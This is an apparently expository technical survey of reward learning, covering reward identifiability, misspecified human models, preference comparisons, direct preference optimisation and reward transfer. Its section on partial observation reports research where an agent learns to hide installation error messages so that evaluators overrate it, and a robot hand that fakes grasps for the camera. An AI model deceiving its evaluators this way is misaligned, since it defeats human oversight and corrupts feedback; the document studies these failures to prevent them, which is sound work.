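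These results make no allowance for a model that is only nearly right. In the drawbridge example, an entropy-maximising driver with α = 1 sets off from home 71.2% of the time and stays in town 94.3% of the time, close to the Boltzmann driver's 73.1% and 95.3%. If the algorithm assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1, it infers costs of about 0.91 and 2.81, a ratio of 3.1 instead of 3. This difference puts the learned reward in the wrong ORD class, even though it and the true reward disagree only about policies very close in value.

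### Why an error of scale does no harm

Both noisy models tolerate an error in their one free parameter. Skalse and Abate argue, based on dimensions, that many other models should do the same.

Policies that give every action a positive probability form a space with one more dimension than the space of ORD classes. In the example with three actions, the policies fill a triangle, while the ORD classes form a circle plus one point. If a behavioural model assigned one policy to each ORD class, and similar policies to similar classes, the circle would become a closed loop in the triangle. The model could not account for a demonstrator whose policy is off the loop. To account for every policy, it must depend on one more quantity besides the ORD class.

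The strength of the preferences is the natural candidate. In the drawbridge example, the two log-odds of a Boltzmann driver with β = 1 give the point (1, 3), which also represented the true reward when we drew the partitions. The point's direction from the origin gives the ORD class, and its distance gives the size of the reward multiplied by β. An algorithm that assumes the wrong β therefore gets the direction right but the size wrong. If it assumed β = 2, for example, it would infer costs of 0.5 and 1.5.

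In a continuous model, small enough changes in the reward cause only small changes in the policy. If the size of the reward makes no difference to such a model's predictions, it must predict the same behaviour whatever the person wants. This is because the model predicts the same policy for R, R/10, R/100 and so on. These rewards approach zero everywhere, so by continuity that policy must be the one for the zero reward, and this holds for every R.

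Together with the result about g(R) = f(t(R)), this means that every continuous model that suffices for ORD tolerates some errors of scale. Its predictions change when we multiply some reward by a positive number, so multiplying that reward before applying the model gives a different model that it tolerates. The proof doesn't show that these are the only errors it tolerates, which depends on whether its predictions also change with other differences within an ORD class.

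The argument doesn't apply to the optimality model because that model isn't continuous. If the reward for a is 3, raising the reward for b from 2.99 to 3.01 switches the predicted behaviour from always choosing a to always choosing b.

### Does it help that real rewards are special?

The guarantees above have to hold for every possible reward function, including ones that no person has. Perhaps the demonstrators that a model isn't robust to would cause errors only for unrealistic rewards. Some ways of using knowledge about which rewards are realistic help more than others.

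Preferring realistic rewards among those that fit the data doesn't help with a wrong model of the demonstrator, just as it doesn't help with ambiguity. If the model suffices for the partition, all the rewards that fit are in the same class, so when that class is wrong, choosing any of them is wrong. Skalse and Abate prove that adding such a preference to the definition of robustness leaves it unchanged.

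A stronger step is to restrict the true and learned rewards to the same smaller set. This can remove some negative results, because the pair of rewards behind such a result may no longer both be in the set. But if the model suffices for the partition without the restriction, then on the smaller set it tolerates only demonstrators who behave, for each reward in the set, like one it already tolerated. For the Boltzmann model and ORD, the only error tolerated is still a wrong β.

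The demonstrator who avoids b, for example, chooses the three actions with probabilities 50%, 10% and 40%. If we know that the true reward consists of the numbers 3, 2 and 0 in some order, there are six candidates, and none predicts these probabilities exactly. Under the formal definition, the algorithm therefore can't explain the data. A real algorithm would probably choose the candidate that makes the observed choices most likely. With β = 1, this is (3, 0, 2), which still has the rewards for b and c swapped.

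If we also know that c is worth 0, only (3, 2, 0) and (2, 3, 0) remain, and the algorithm correctly chooses (3, 2, 0). But then the demonstrations only have to show whether a or b is better. We supplied the fact that c is worst, and the demonstrations were evidence against it.

**Restricting the set of rewards can also make an algorithm less robust.** Skalse and Abate state that a model's tolerance always carries over to a smaller set of rewards, as long as the model and the demonstrator still differ on that set. Their proof overlooks the condition that, for each reward in the smaller set, the demonstrator's behaviour must match what the model predicts for some reward in that set. This condition can fail for the smaller set even if it holds for the set of all rewards.

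Fixing the scale of rewards in advance can make a harmless error in β harmful. Suppose we scale all rewards so that the best action is worth 3 and the worst is worth 0. Every ORD class in the three-action example, apart from the one where all actions tie, still contains exactly one such reward. But if the algorithm assumes β = 2 when the true value is 1, it can no longer learn (1.5, 1, 0). The best fit among the rewards it may choose is about (3, 2.48, 0), which overvalues b and is in the wrong ORD class.

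The algorithm can easily avoid this by learning the reward first and rescaling it afterwards, or by fixing the scale and estimating β from the data. The problem also doesn't arise for sets of reward functions that contain every positive multiple of their members, such as the set of all weighted sums of given features.

Restrictions reduce ambiguity more than they increase robustness. If every action has a reward of either 0 or 1, optimal behaviour determines the ranking of all policies in the three-action example, as the previous section explained. Even then, the optimality model tolerates no errors, because its ambiguity still equals the partition.

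**A prior gives a probabilistic guarantee.** Suppose a set of likely rewards contains the true one with a probability of 95%, and the algorithm returns a reward from this set whenever one fits the data. If its model is robust on that set, it finds the right class with a probability of at least 95%. Skalse and Abate give sparse rewards, which are zero almost everywhere, as an example of such a set. The model must still be robust on the set, but we can ignore what would happen for rewards outside it, which have a total probability of 5%.

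With only a few demonstrations, a prior can also reduce ordinary statistical error, which the theory doesn't cover.

### Can a better model of people solve the problem?

There is good evidence that the standard models are wrong about people. Skalse and Abate cite Orsini and colleagues (2021), who found observable differences between human demonstrations and artificial ones that follow the standard assumptions. Under OPT, these differences don't matter for an algorithm that assumes Boltzmann rationality as long as the best actions are still the most common, but under ORD nearly any difference matters.

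Some researchers have therefore built particular human tendencies into the behavioural model. Evans and colleagues modelled people who discount the future hyperbolically, meaning they are especially impatient about short delays, and Singh and colleagues modelled people who are sensitive to risk. The 2021 experiments by Chan and colleagues, covering many models from behavioural psychology, support this approach but don't show how accurate a model must be for the learned reward to fall in the right class. The theorems establish this for the three standard models, but Skalse and Abate leave hyperbolic discounting and prospect theory, a leading account of how people treat risk, for future work.

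Another option is to learn the behavioural model from data. In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried learning the model and the reward in separate steps, and concluded that this approach faces significant practical challenges. Learning both at once from the same behaviour is harder still. In 2018, Armstrong and Mindermann proved that degenerate solutions always exist, which fit the behaviour but don't describe what the person wants, and that preferring simple explanations doesn't eliminate them.

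The three-action example shows how such solutions arise. Someone who chooses a, b and c with probabilities 70.5%, 25.9% and 3.5% could be any of the following people:

- someone with the reward (3, 2, 0) who usually chooses well
- someone with the reward (−3, −2, 0) who usually chooses badly, as if β were −1
- someone with the reward (0, 0, 0) who chooses with these probabilities out of habit

The first two people rank all policies in opposite orders, and the third is indifferent between them. We can't work out which one we are observing from more demonstrations of the same kind, because all three would behave identically. We would need other evidence about how the person makes decisions, such as their choices in a task where we already know what they want.

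## Which partition suits rewards learned from human comparisons?

Comparisons usually reveal more about the true reward than ORD requires, as long as people's mistakes follow a known pattern. Whether they reveal enough depends on how developers use the learned reward. Picking the best of several answers requires less than ORD, but the usual way of training language models requires more, because doubling the reward changes the result.

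### Four ways to ask for comparisons

Skalse and colleagues worked out what an algorithm can learn from unlimited comparisons of several kinds. Some involve whole journeys, which begin in a starting state and never end. Others involve clips, which can begin anywhere and have any length. In the noisy versions, a person prefers the first of two options with probability

exp(βG₁) / (exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂)),

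where G₁ and G₂ are the returns and β is the person's inverse temperature, which the algorithm knows. The table assumes that every state is reachable.

| Data | Changes of reward that the data can't detect | Enough for ORD? |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of clips | Changes to the rewards for impossible moves | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole journeys | The same, plus potential shaping with equal potential in all starting states | Yes |
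| Choices between gambles over whole journeys | The same as for noisy whole journeys, plus positive scaling | Yes |
| Error-free comparisons | Positive scaling at least, and much more in some environments | Not always |

Comparisons between clips determine the reward almost completely because some clips are very short. If one clip is a single step and the other has no steps, the second has a return of 0. The reward for the single step can then be calculated from the probability of preferring the first clip. Shaping would change this probability, so a shaped reward would not fit the data.

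Comparing whole journeys leaves more reward functions indistinguishable than comparing parts of journeys. If the potential is the same in all starting states, shaping changes every journey's return by the same amount, so no comparison of whole journeys can reveal the shaping. If home and town were starting states with different potentials, comparing a journey from home with one from town would reveal it.

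### Why mistakes are informative

Error-free comparisons don't always determine even the OPT class. In the earlier example, an apple is worth 10, a banana 4 and chocolate 0. Suppose an agent can choose the banana or a box that is equally likely to contain the apple or the chocolate, and then the episode ends. The box is better because it is worth 5 on average. If the banana were worth 6, the banana would be better. But someone who never makes mistakes would give the same answers in both cases, preferring the apple to the banana and the banana to the chocolate.

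Someone who makes mistakes according to the formula, with β = 0.1, answers differently in the two cases.

| Comparison | Banana worth 4 | Banana worth 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers apple to banana | 65% | 60% |
| Prefers banana to chocolate | 60% | 65% |
| Prefers apple to chocolate | 73% | 73% |

As with Boltzmann-rational demonstrators, mistakes are more common when two options are close in value. Dividing the log odds of choosing one over the other by β gives the exact difference between their values.

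Gambles provide the same information even if the person makes no mistakes. Suppose we offer a person a choice between the banana and a box that contains the apple with probability p and the chocolate otherwise. If the banana is worth 4, they are indifferent when p is 40%. If it is worth 6, they are indifferent when p is 60%.

Longer clips can also make error-free comparisons informative. In the example with one state and three actions, choosing b twice returns 3.8 under the reward (3, 2, 0) and 1.9 under (3, 1, 0), while choosing a and then c returns 3 under both, so one error-free comparison of these clips distinguishes the two rewards. As we saw earlier, if γ is at least 0.5 and every conceivable journey is possible, the order of all journeys determines their returns up to positive scaling and a constant, so error-free comparisons are enough for ORD.

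Skalse and colleagues warn that the benefit of noise depends heavily on its exact form. Suppose someone picks the better item 90% of the time, however much better it is. No reward fits these answers exactly, because the formula predicts more mistakes when the banana is compared with either the apple or the chocolate than when those two are compared with each other. If each pair appears equally often, the closest fit puts the banana halfway between the other two, wherever between them its true value lies.

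The benefit also depends on having enough data. With β = 1, a person makes one mistake in about 150 comparisons when the returns differ by 5, and one in about 22,000 when they differ by 10, so a small data set isn't enough to estimate the size of such differences.

Some departures from the formula are harmless. A person might judge a clip partly by where it ends, adding the discounted V* of the last state to the clip's reward and subtracting the V* of the first. In the drawbridge example, a clip of the driver reaching town earns 1, and a clip of the driver staying there earns 2. Including these values changes the scores to 1 + 0.5 × 4 − 2 = 1 and 2 + 0.5 × 4 − 4 = 0, so the person prefers the first clip. An algorithm that assumes people count only rewards will learn the wrong reward function, but it will differ from the true one only by potential shaping, so it will be in the right ORD class.

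### Comparisons of answers to the same prompt

With language models, people usually compare two answers to the same prompt. Let r(x, y) be the reward for answer y to prompt x. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the standard behavioural model in 1952. It is the formula for noisy comparisons with β = 1 and with G₁ and G₂ replaced by r(x, y₁) and r(x, y₂).

Unlike the comparisons of clips, these comparisons are always between answers to the same prompt. We can therefore add 10 to the reward of every answer to a request for a poem, and subtract 5 from the reward of every answer to an arithmetic question, without changing any predicted comparison. The log odds determine the difference in reward between any two answers to the same prompt, so the only changes that leave every prediction the same are those that add a constant to the rewards of all answers to a prompt.

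Such a shift is potential shaping. The prompt is the starting state and the episode ends after the answer, so shaping subtracts the prompt's potential from the reward. The potentials can differ between prompts because people never compare answers to different prompts.

The data can't show whether a good poem is worth more than a correct sum, but this doesn't matter for ranking policies. A language model doesn't choose its prompts, so adding a constant to the reward of every response to a given prompt changes the expected return of every policy by the same amount. Comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry model are therefore enough for ORD.

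### Training without a separate reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used the same equivalence class to simplify the training of language models. With a reward model in hand, developers usually search for a policy π that maximises

expected reward − β × (average of log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]).

Here π_ref is the reference model, which is the language model before this stage of training, and the average is over the answers that π gives. This average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 if π equals π_ref and grows as π departs from it. The number β is now the weight of the penalty and has nothing to do with how often people make mistakes. The best policy is

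π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to 1.

Rafailov and colleagues call two rewards equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt. They prove two lemmas about such rewards:

- Equivalent rewards give the same preference probabilities under the Bradley–Terry model, and under its extension to rankings of several answers.
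- Equivalent rewards have the same optimal policy in the penalised problem.

The second lemma holds because a shift of f(x) multiplies both exp(r(x, y)/β) and Z(x) by exp(f(x)/β), which cancels. The converses also hold if the reference model gives every answer a positive probability. For the penalised problem, rearranging the formula for the best policy gives

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x),

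so the policy determines the reward up to a term that depends only on the prompt. Comparisons therefore contain exactly as much information about the reward as penalised training needs.

The first term on the right is a reward in the same class as r. Suppose the reference model gives three answers with equal probability, their rewards are (3, 2, 0), and β = 1. The first term is then (0.75, −0.25, −2.25), or each original reward minus 2.25. Rafailov and colleagues put this term into the Bradley–Terry formula, where Z(x) cancels, and adjust the language model's probabilities directly to fit people's choices. This method, direct preference optimisation, needs no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. In experiments with language models of up to 6 billion parameters, it controlled the sentiment of the text better than PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and did at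 least as well at summaries and dialogue.

### Picking an answer and training a model

Developers who fit a reward model can also use it without further training. In best-of-n selection, the reference model writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. The selection depends only on how the answers to each prompt are ranked, so the coarsest safe partition groups rewards that give the same rankings.

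The next table compares this with penalised training, for a true reward of (3, 2, 0) and a reference model that gives answers a, b and c with equal probability. It shows how often the user sees each answer.

| Learned reward | Best of 4: a, b, c | Penalised training with β = 1: a, b, c |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 2, 0) | 80%, 19%, 1% | 70.5%, 25.9%, 3.5% |
| (13, 12, 10) | 80%, 19%, 1% | 70.5%, 25.9%, 3.5% |
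| (6, 4, 0) | 80%, 19%, 1% | 87.9%, 11.9%, 0.2% |
| (3, 1, 0) | 80%, 19%, 1% | 84.4%, 11.4%, 4.2% |
| (2, 3, 0) | 19%, 80%, 1% | 25.9%, 70.5%, 3.5% |

Doubling the reward keeps it in the same ORD class but changes the trained policy, because it has the same effect as halving β. The average true reward rises from 2.64 to 2.87, but the KL divergence from the reference model almost doubles, from 0.38 to 0.72, so the true reward minus the penalty falls from 2.25 to 2.16. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the language model close to the kinds of answers on which the reward model is accurate. A learned reward that is too large weakens this effect.

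For penalised training, the right partition is therefore the one that ignores only prompt-dependent shifts. It is finer than ORD, which is finer than the partition for best-of-n. For example, doubling the rewards for one prompt but not for another preserves the ranking of answers to each prompt but changes the ORD class, because a policy that does better than another on the first prompt and worse on the second may now rank above it.

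The finer partition allows no error in the behavioural model, because the ambiguity of Bradley–Terry comparisons equals the partition, just as the ambiguity of the optimality model equals OPT. If raters are twice as consistent as the algorithm assumes, the algorithm learns (6, 4, 0) instead of (3, 2, 0). Developers who notice this can correct it by doubling β. But if raters are more consistent on some prompts than on others, no single β corrects the error on every prompt.

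Best-of-n needs much weaker assumptions about the rater. It works whenever the rater's choices fit the Bradley–Terry formula for some set of scores that ranks the answers to each prompt in the true order.

### Does ranking accuracy predict the results of training?

Developers usually judge a reward model by its ranking accuracy, the share of pairs of answers that it ranks as people do. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that a reward model with perfect accuracy is always optimal for best-of-n, but shows that it can be a poor choice for training.

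Their explanation involves reward variance, which measures how spread out the rewards are over the answers a language model is likely to give. Policy gradient methods, the usual training methods, make many small changes to the model's probabilities, each in the direction that raises the expected reward fastest. If all the likely answers have nearly the same reward, no small change raises the expected reward much, and training is slow. Razin and colleagues prove that the minimum time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3, so dividing the variance by 1,000 makes this lower bound ten times larger.

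A reward model can rank every answer correctly and still have arbitrarily low variance, because it can give almost equal scores to all the likely answers. Another model can rank nearly all answers wrongly but give one good answer a much higher score than the rest. Razin and colleagues prove that training with the first model can take arbitrarily long to produce an improvement that training with the second produces quickly.

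To test this, they used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human judgement, so that they could measure the "true" reward of any answer. They trained five reward models on its preferences, varying the share of prompts for which the pairs of answers came from the language model they planned to train. The other pairs came from a public data set. They made a sixth reward model by compressing the differences between the true rewards without changing the order of the rewards. Then they put all the rewards on the same scale and used each reward model to train a language model with 2.8 billion parameters.

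| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the language model's answers | Accuracy on the data set's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the language model | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Pairs from the language model for half the prompts | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| All pairs from the data set | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

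The compressed reward raised the true reward significantly more slowly than less accurate reward models did. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own answers. The negative correlation is partly due to including a reward model built to be accurate but slow to raise the true reward, and Razin and colleagues caution that the relationship varies with the choice of reward models. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

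During the first couple of passes, one of the learned reward models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself did. This doesn't contradict the criterion, because the true reward may be slow to learn from, and a learned reward in the same class is then equally slow. Prompt-dependent shifts don't change the direction of any training step, so a learned reward in the right class has the same effect as the true reward at every stage of training, if we ignore random variation. The advantage of the less accurate reward models was also temporary, since with longer training on them the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

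Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, explain how a wrong reward can speed up training. Suppose the best answer has reward 1 and probability 1%, a mediocre answer has reward 0.8 and probability 20%, and all other answers have reward −1. The average reward is then −0.62. In their simplest setting, training changes the language model's internal score for an answer at a rate equal to the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the average. This rate is about 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016 for the best answer and 0.2 × 1.42 = 0.284 for the mediocre one. The mediocre answer therefore becomes the most likely one first, and the model can keep favoring it for a long time.

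If the learned reward wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1 as well, the average falls to −0.98 and only the best answer gains. The learned reward is in the wrong class for best-of-n and for ORD, but it leads to the best answer sooner. Shang and colleagues also found that this can happen in practice. They trained a language model to satisfy two constraints at once, such as starting the response with a verb. When one constraint was much easier than the other, giving half the reward for each sometimes led the model to learn only the easier one, while rewarding it only when it met both constraints led it to learn both.

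Researchers trained four language models with each of 13 reward models and compared the reward models' ranking accuracy with the gain in true reward. They also tried a version that ignores a mistake if all the worse answers still score below the language model's average. This version usually predicted the gain better, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and were negative in some settings.

Best-of-n results are also an unreliable guide to training. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) compares several reward models on the same 500 prompts. Three of them did about equally well in best-of-n selection, but two of those three quickly led to reward hacking when used for training.

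Accuracy can also miss errors about ties, since many tests include only pairs in which one answer is better. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) reports that many popular reward models give different scores to equally good answers. If three answers have true rewards (3, 3, 0) and learned rewards (3, 2, 0), the reward model ranks both untied pairs correctly, but penalised training with β = 1 makes the first answer almost three times as common as the second. In the paper's experiments, sorting answers into groups and giving every answer in a group the same reward led to less reward hacking and better policies.

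Finally, a reward model can be accurate on a test set but inaccurate on the answers that training produces, so, as Liu and colleagues point out, good predictions about the original answers don't guarantee good behaviour once the policy has changed. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) demonstrates this in a problem with one state, where the actions are points in a square. The reward model was accurate for the initial policy, but its accuracy fell as the policy changed, and the true reward rose at first and then declined. Refitting the reward model for the new policy and repeating the process produced a nearly optimal policy in three rounds. The partition criterion is stricter than any such accuracy test, because it requires the learned reward to be right about every answer, including those the current policy almost never gives.

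### When evaluators see only part of what happened

The discussion so far has assumed that people know what they are comparing. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies evaluators who see only part of what an agent did. In one example, an agent is supposed to install software and can add a command that hides error messages. The evaluator reads the log, but an empty log could mean either that the agent hid a failed installation or that it never tried.

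Suppose installation succeeds half the time and the true rewards are 4 for success, −2 for a visible failure, −4 for a hidden failure and 0 for not trying. Trying is then worth 1 on average if errors are visible and 0 if they are hidden. An evaluator who sees an empty log thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure, and so values the log at 0.1 × (−4) = −0.4. If the algorithm assumes the evaluator saw everything, it will learn that hiding errors is worth ½ × 4 + ½ × (−0.4) = 1.8. This is more than the 1 for trying openly, so the agent will hide them.

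Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because the agent does better under the learned reward by making the evaluator overestimate its results. In the opposite problem, overjustification, the agent gives up some true reward to avoid being underestimated. To prove that an installation worked, for example, it may produce long logs that the evaluator would rather not read. They prove that if the evaluator always sees the same thing in a given state, and the policies that are best under the learned reward differ from the truly best ones, then at least one of these problems occurs.

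This is misspecification, and a better behavioural model can remove it. If the algorithm knows what the evaluator believes after seeing each log, it can treat each comparison as a comparison of average returns under those beliefs. A second problem, ambiguity, remains. If two outcomes look the same to the evaluator, the algorithm can learn only their average value from the evaluator's answers.

In the example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was ready to hide errors. Suppose the evaluator thinks there is a 75% chance that the agent wasn't. The true reward is 4 in both cases, but a reward of 0 for an open success and 16 for a success with errors hidden would have the same average. Under this second reward, trying openly is worth −1 and trying with errors hidden is worth 6. Both rewards fit every comparison, yet they have different optimal policies, so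 even unlimited data and a correct model of the evaluator can't determine the OPT class.

This ambiguity resembles successor redistribution, but it isn't harmless, because the average is computed from the evaluator's beliefs and the agent decides whether to hide errors from the evaluator.

Lang and colleagues prove that, in general, the comparisons determine the return function up to a constant and any change that meets two conditions. The change must average to zero under the evaluator's beliefs for every possible observation, and it must be a sum of rewards for single steps. In their example with long logs, only a change of zero meets both conditions, so the comparisons determine the optimal policy.

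Lang and colleagues tested both examples with a simulated evaluator in four settings. An algorithm that didn't account for what the evaluator couldn't see never found the optimal policy. An algorithm that was given the evaluator's beliefs found it in three of the four. In the fourth, it learned to hide errors because the comparisons were ambiguous. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the comparisons were ambiguous there too. They prove that when there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the learned returns.

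But nobody forms beliefs about every detail of a computer's state. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) therefore assumes that evaluators think in terms of features. The paper discusses an earlier experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators sometimes gave it credit for a grasp when the hand was only between the ball and the camera. If the algorithm takes into account that the evaluators believed they saw a grasp, it can reward grasping instead of the hand's position.

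Suppose the evaluator scores each video by the grasps and collisions it appears to show. A video with one grasp and no collisions scores 5, and one with a grasp and two collisions scores 3. A grasp is therefore worth 5 and a collision −1, even if the evaluator misjudged both videos. But if every video appeared to show one grasp and one collision, and scored 4, the algorithm couldn't tell whether the evaluator valued the grasp or the collision.

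Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the true features of every possible journey are a weighted sum of the features that evaluators believe they see in some set of observations. The evaluators' beliefs can be wrong, as long as they are varied enough and the algorithm knows what they are. The algorithm doesn't need the evaluators' exact list of features. A broader model works if it can represent every combination of returns and feedback that the true model allows and leaves no ambiguity of its own. Lang and Forré suggest building such a model from the internal features of an existing AI system, but they leave testing to future work.

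## Does the guarantee survive a change of environment or discount rate?

The guarantee doesn't survive either change if the learned reward comes from demonstrations in a single environment. OPT and ORD are both defined for one transition function τ and one discount rate γ. A learned reward can be in the right class where the demonstrations took place and still lead to the wrong choice in an almost identical environment. Skalse and colleagues give the common example of a reward learned in simulation that has to work in a real environment that behaves slightly differently.

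### When the odds change

Suppose an agent chooses between a gamble and a sure reward of 0.2, and then the episode ends. The gamble leads to state x or state y with equal probability. The true reward is 1 for reaching x and 0 for reaching y, but the algorithm learns 101 and −100. The average is still 0.5, so this is successor redistribution, and the learned reward is in the right ORD class. The table shows what happens if the probabilities shift by one percentage point.

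| Chance of x | True value of the gamble | Learned value of the gamble | Choice under the learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | Gamble (correct) |
| 49% | 0.49 | −1.51 | Sure reward (wrong) |

Each percentage point of shift changes the true value by 0.01 and the learned value by 2.01. If the redistribution used larger numbers, an even smaller shift would be harmful.

Preferring small rewards doesn't solve this, because no rule for choosing among the candidates works for every true reward. For instance, someone might be lukewarm about a business venture because a large possible gain and a large possible loss nearly cancel. If the true rewards are 101 and −100, the venture is worth 0.5 at a 50% chance of success but −1.51 at 49%. An algorithm that learned a reward of 0.5 for both states would still recommend it at 49%.

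Skalse and colleagues prove a general version. We can pick any target number for each action whose odds change, and some redistribution of the rewards will make every such action's average reward equal its target under the new odds. The averages under the old odds stay the same. For example, setting the rewards to −324.5 for x and 325.5 for y makes the gamble worth 7 when x has a 49% chance, and the average at even odds is still 0.5. This is always possible because two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other. If the odds change for every action, the old demonstrations place no limits on the average rewards in the new environment.

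Skalse and Abate illustrate the problem with a grid that has a slippery floor, where an attempt to move right ends straight right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. Suppose one reward function gives −1 for a step straight right and 2 for a diagonal step to the right, with the signs reversed for steps to the left. Moving right then earns 1 on average, the same as under a second reward function that gives 1 for every step to the right and −1 for every step to the left. On a dry floor, where the agent always goes straight, the better direction is left under the first reward function and right under the second.

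### When the discount rate changes

Potential shaping adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward at each step, and these terms cancel along a trajectory only if the agent discounts at the same rate γ. Suppose the learned reward equals the true one plus shaping with γ = 0.99, and the agent uses γ = 0.98. Shaping with γ = 0.98 would be harmless, but the learned reward adds a further 0.01 × Φ(s') at every step, which is 10 when Φ(s') is 1,000.

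Skalse and Abate use an environment that shows the effect, where an agent goes from one place to another either directly or through a midpoint. Let Φ be 1,000 at the midpoint and 0 elsewhere. Shaping then adds 990 to the first leg of the detour and subtracts 1,000 from the second. At γ = 0.99, these changes cancel, since 990 − 0.99 × 1,000 = 0. At γ = 0.98, they add 990 − 980 = 10 to the value of the detour. If the detour is worth 5 less than the direct route under the true reward, the agent will wrongly take it.

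If the potential were 1,000 everywhere, every step would add the same extra 10 to the reward, and the ranking of policies wouldn't change. The harm comes from actions that lead to states with different potentials.

### The general theorems

Call a behavioural model insensitive to a change of reward if the change never affects the behaviour it predicts. Skalse and Abate prove two results about such models:

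- **If a model is insensitive to redistribution under τ₁, its data can't guarantee the right OPT class under any other transition function τ₂.**
- **If a model is insensitive to shaping with γ₁, its data can't guarantee the right OPT class at any other discount rate γ₂, unless τ is trivial.**

A transition function is trivial if, in each state, all actions lead to the same next states with the same probabilities. The agent then never has to choose between a small reward soon and a larger one later, so the discount rate doesn't affect which policies are optimal.

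Since ORD is finer than OPT, both negative results also hold for ORD. The optimality, Boltzmann and entropy models are insensitive to both changes, so both results apply to them. The first also applies to any model that computes behaviour from Q*.

Similar failures occur if the algorithm assumes the wrong τ or γ while learning. Suppose the person knows that the chance of reaching x is 49%, while the algorithm assumes 50%. The person values the gamble at 0.49. To match that value, the algorithm might learn rewards of 100.49 for x and −99.51 for y, which average 0.49 at even odds but −1.51 at the real odds.

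In general, suppose the algorithm assumes τ₁, the person faces a different τ₂, and the agent uses the learned reward under τ₃. If τ₃ differs from τ₁, the assumed model wouldn't suffice even if it were correct. If τ₃ equals τ₁, it differs from τ₂, so even the correct model wouldn't suffice, and we saw earlier that a wrong model can't succeed where the correct one fails. An insensitive model therefore tolerates no error in τ, whatever τ₃ is. The same argument works for γ when τ isn't trivial. Skalse and Abate find the result for γ surprising, because researchers usually choose the discount rate somewhat arbitrarily and often can't work out afterwards which rate produced a given policy.

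In their 2022 paper, Skalse and Abate presumed that small errors in τ and γ would at least leave the policy ranking similar. In a later article, they proved that even this isn't guaranteed.

**The guarantee still holds under a new starting distribution**, as we saw earlier, as long as the agent could reach every state in the original environment. For a language model, the prompt is the starting state, so the guarantee still holds when the same prompts appear in a different mix.

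### People who don't discount at a constant rate

People often seem to discount hyperbolically. In the simplest version, a reward t steps away is weighted by 1/(1 + kt), where a larger k means more impatience. With k = 1, the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Each weight is a different fraction of the one before (1/2, then 2/3, then 3/4), so no single γ describes this discounting.

Suppose such a person opens a savings account that pays 10 after one step or 16 after two. When they open it, the two payments are worth 10/2 = 5 and 16/3 ≈ 5.3, so they plan to wait. One step later, the payments are worth 10 and 16/2 = 8, so they take the 10. Someone who foresees this may choose an account that locks the money in until the second payment.

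An algorithm that assumes a constant γ can't explain these choices by impatience. It infers from the open account that 10 now is better than 16 one step later, but from the choice of a locked account that the locked 16 is better than 10 one step earlier. To fit both choices, it must assign a higher reward to the same 16 when it comes from a locked account, so it wrongly interprets a way of resisting temptation as a liking for locked accounts.

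Modelling the impatience correctly isn't always enough. In the environment with the midpoint, suppose we add 10 to the reward for the first leg of the detour and subtract 20 from the reward for the second. When the hyperbolic person with k = 1 chooses a route, these changes cancel, since 10 − 20/2 = 0. They have no further choice at the midpoint, so we can't detect the change from their behaviour. But for an agent with γ = 0.9, the detour is now worth 8 less, since 10 − 0.9 × 20 = −8, and this can change the best route.

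The theorem about τ also covers hyperbolic discounting if the person responds only to average rewards, because redistribution then doesn't affect their behaviour. The theorem about γ doesn't apply directly, because shaping with a fixed γ doesn't cancel under hyperbolic discounting.

### Is there a class for every environment?

One response is to use a finer partition, which puts two rewards in the same class only if they agree in every environment. Skalse and Abate consider two definitions of this partition, which turn out to differ.

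The stricter definition puts two rewards in the same class if they give the same preferences between all probability distributions over journeys from the same state. This happens exactly when the rewards differ by shaping and positive scaling. For journeys from a given state, these only multiply returns by a positive number and add a constant, which preserves preferences by von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

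The other definition groups two rewards if they rank all policies alike under every τ. One might expect this to give the same classes, but Skalse and Abate found a counterexample. All rewards are zero except those for taking action a₁ in state s₁:

| Next state after a₁ in s₁ | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| s₁ | 1 | 0.5 |
| s₂ | 0.5 | 1 |

In any environment where taking a₁ in s₁ can lead to s₁ or s₂, doing so gives a positive average reward under both functions. No other state-action pair gives any reward, so both functions rank policies by how often they take a₁ in s₁, with earlier times counting more. If a₁ leads to neither state, all policies tie under both functions. The two functions therefore rank policies the same way under every τ.

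But no combination of shaping and scaling turns one function into the other. Shaping would make some of the zero rewards nonzero, unless the potential is zero in both states, and scaling alone can't swap 1 and 0.5. The functions do rank two journeys differently when each takes a₁ once but one lands in s₁ and the other in s₂. No policy can choose between them, because the environment determines where a₁ leads.

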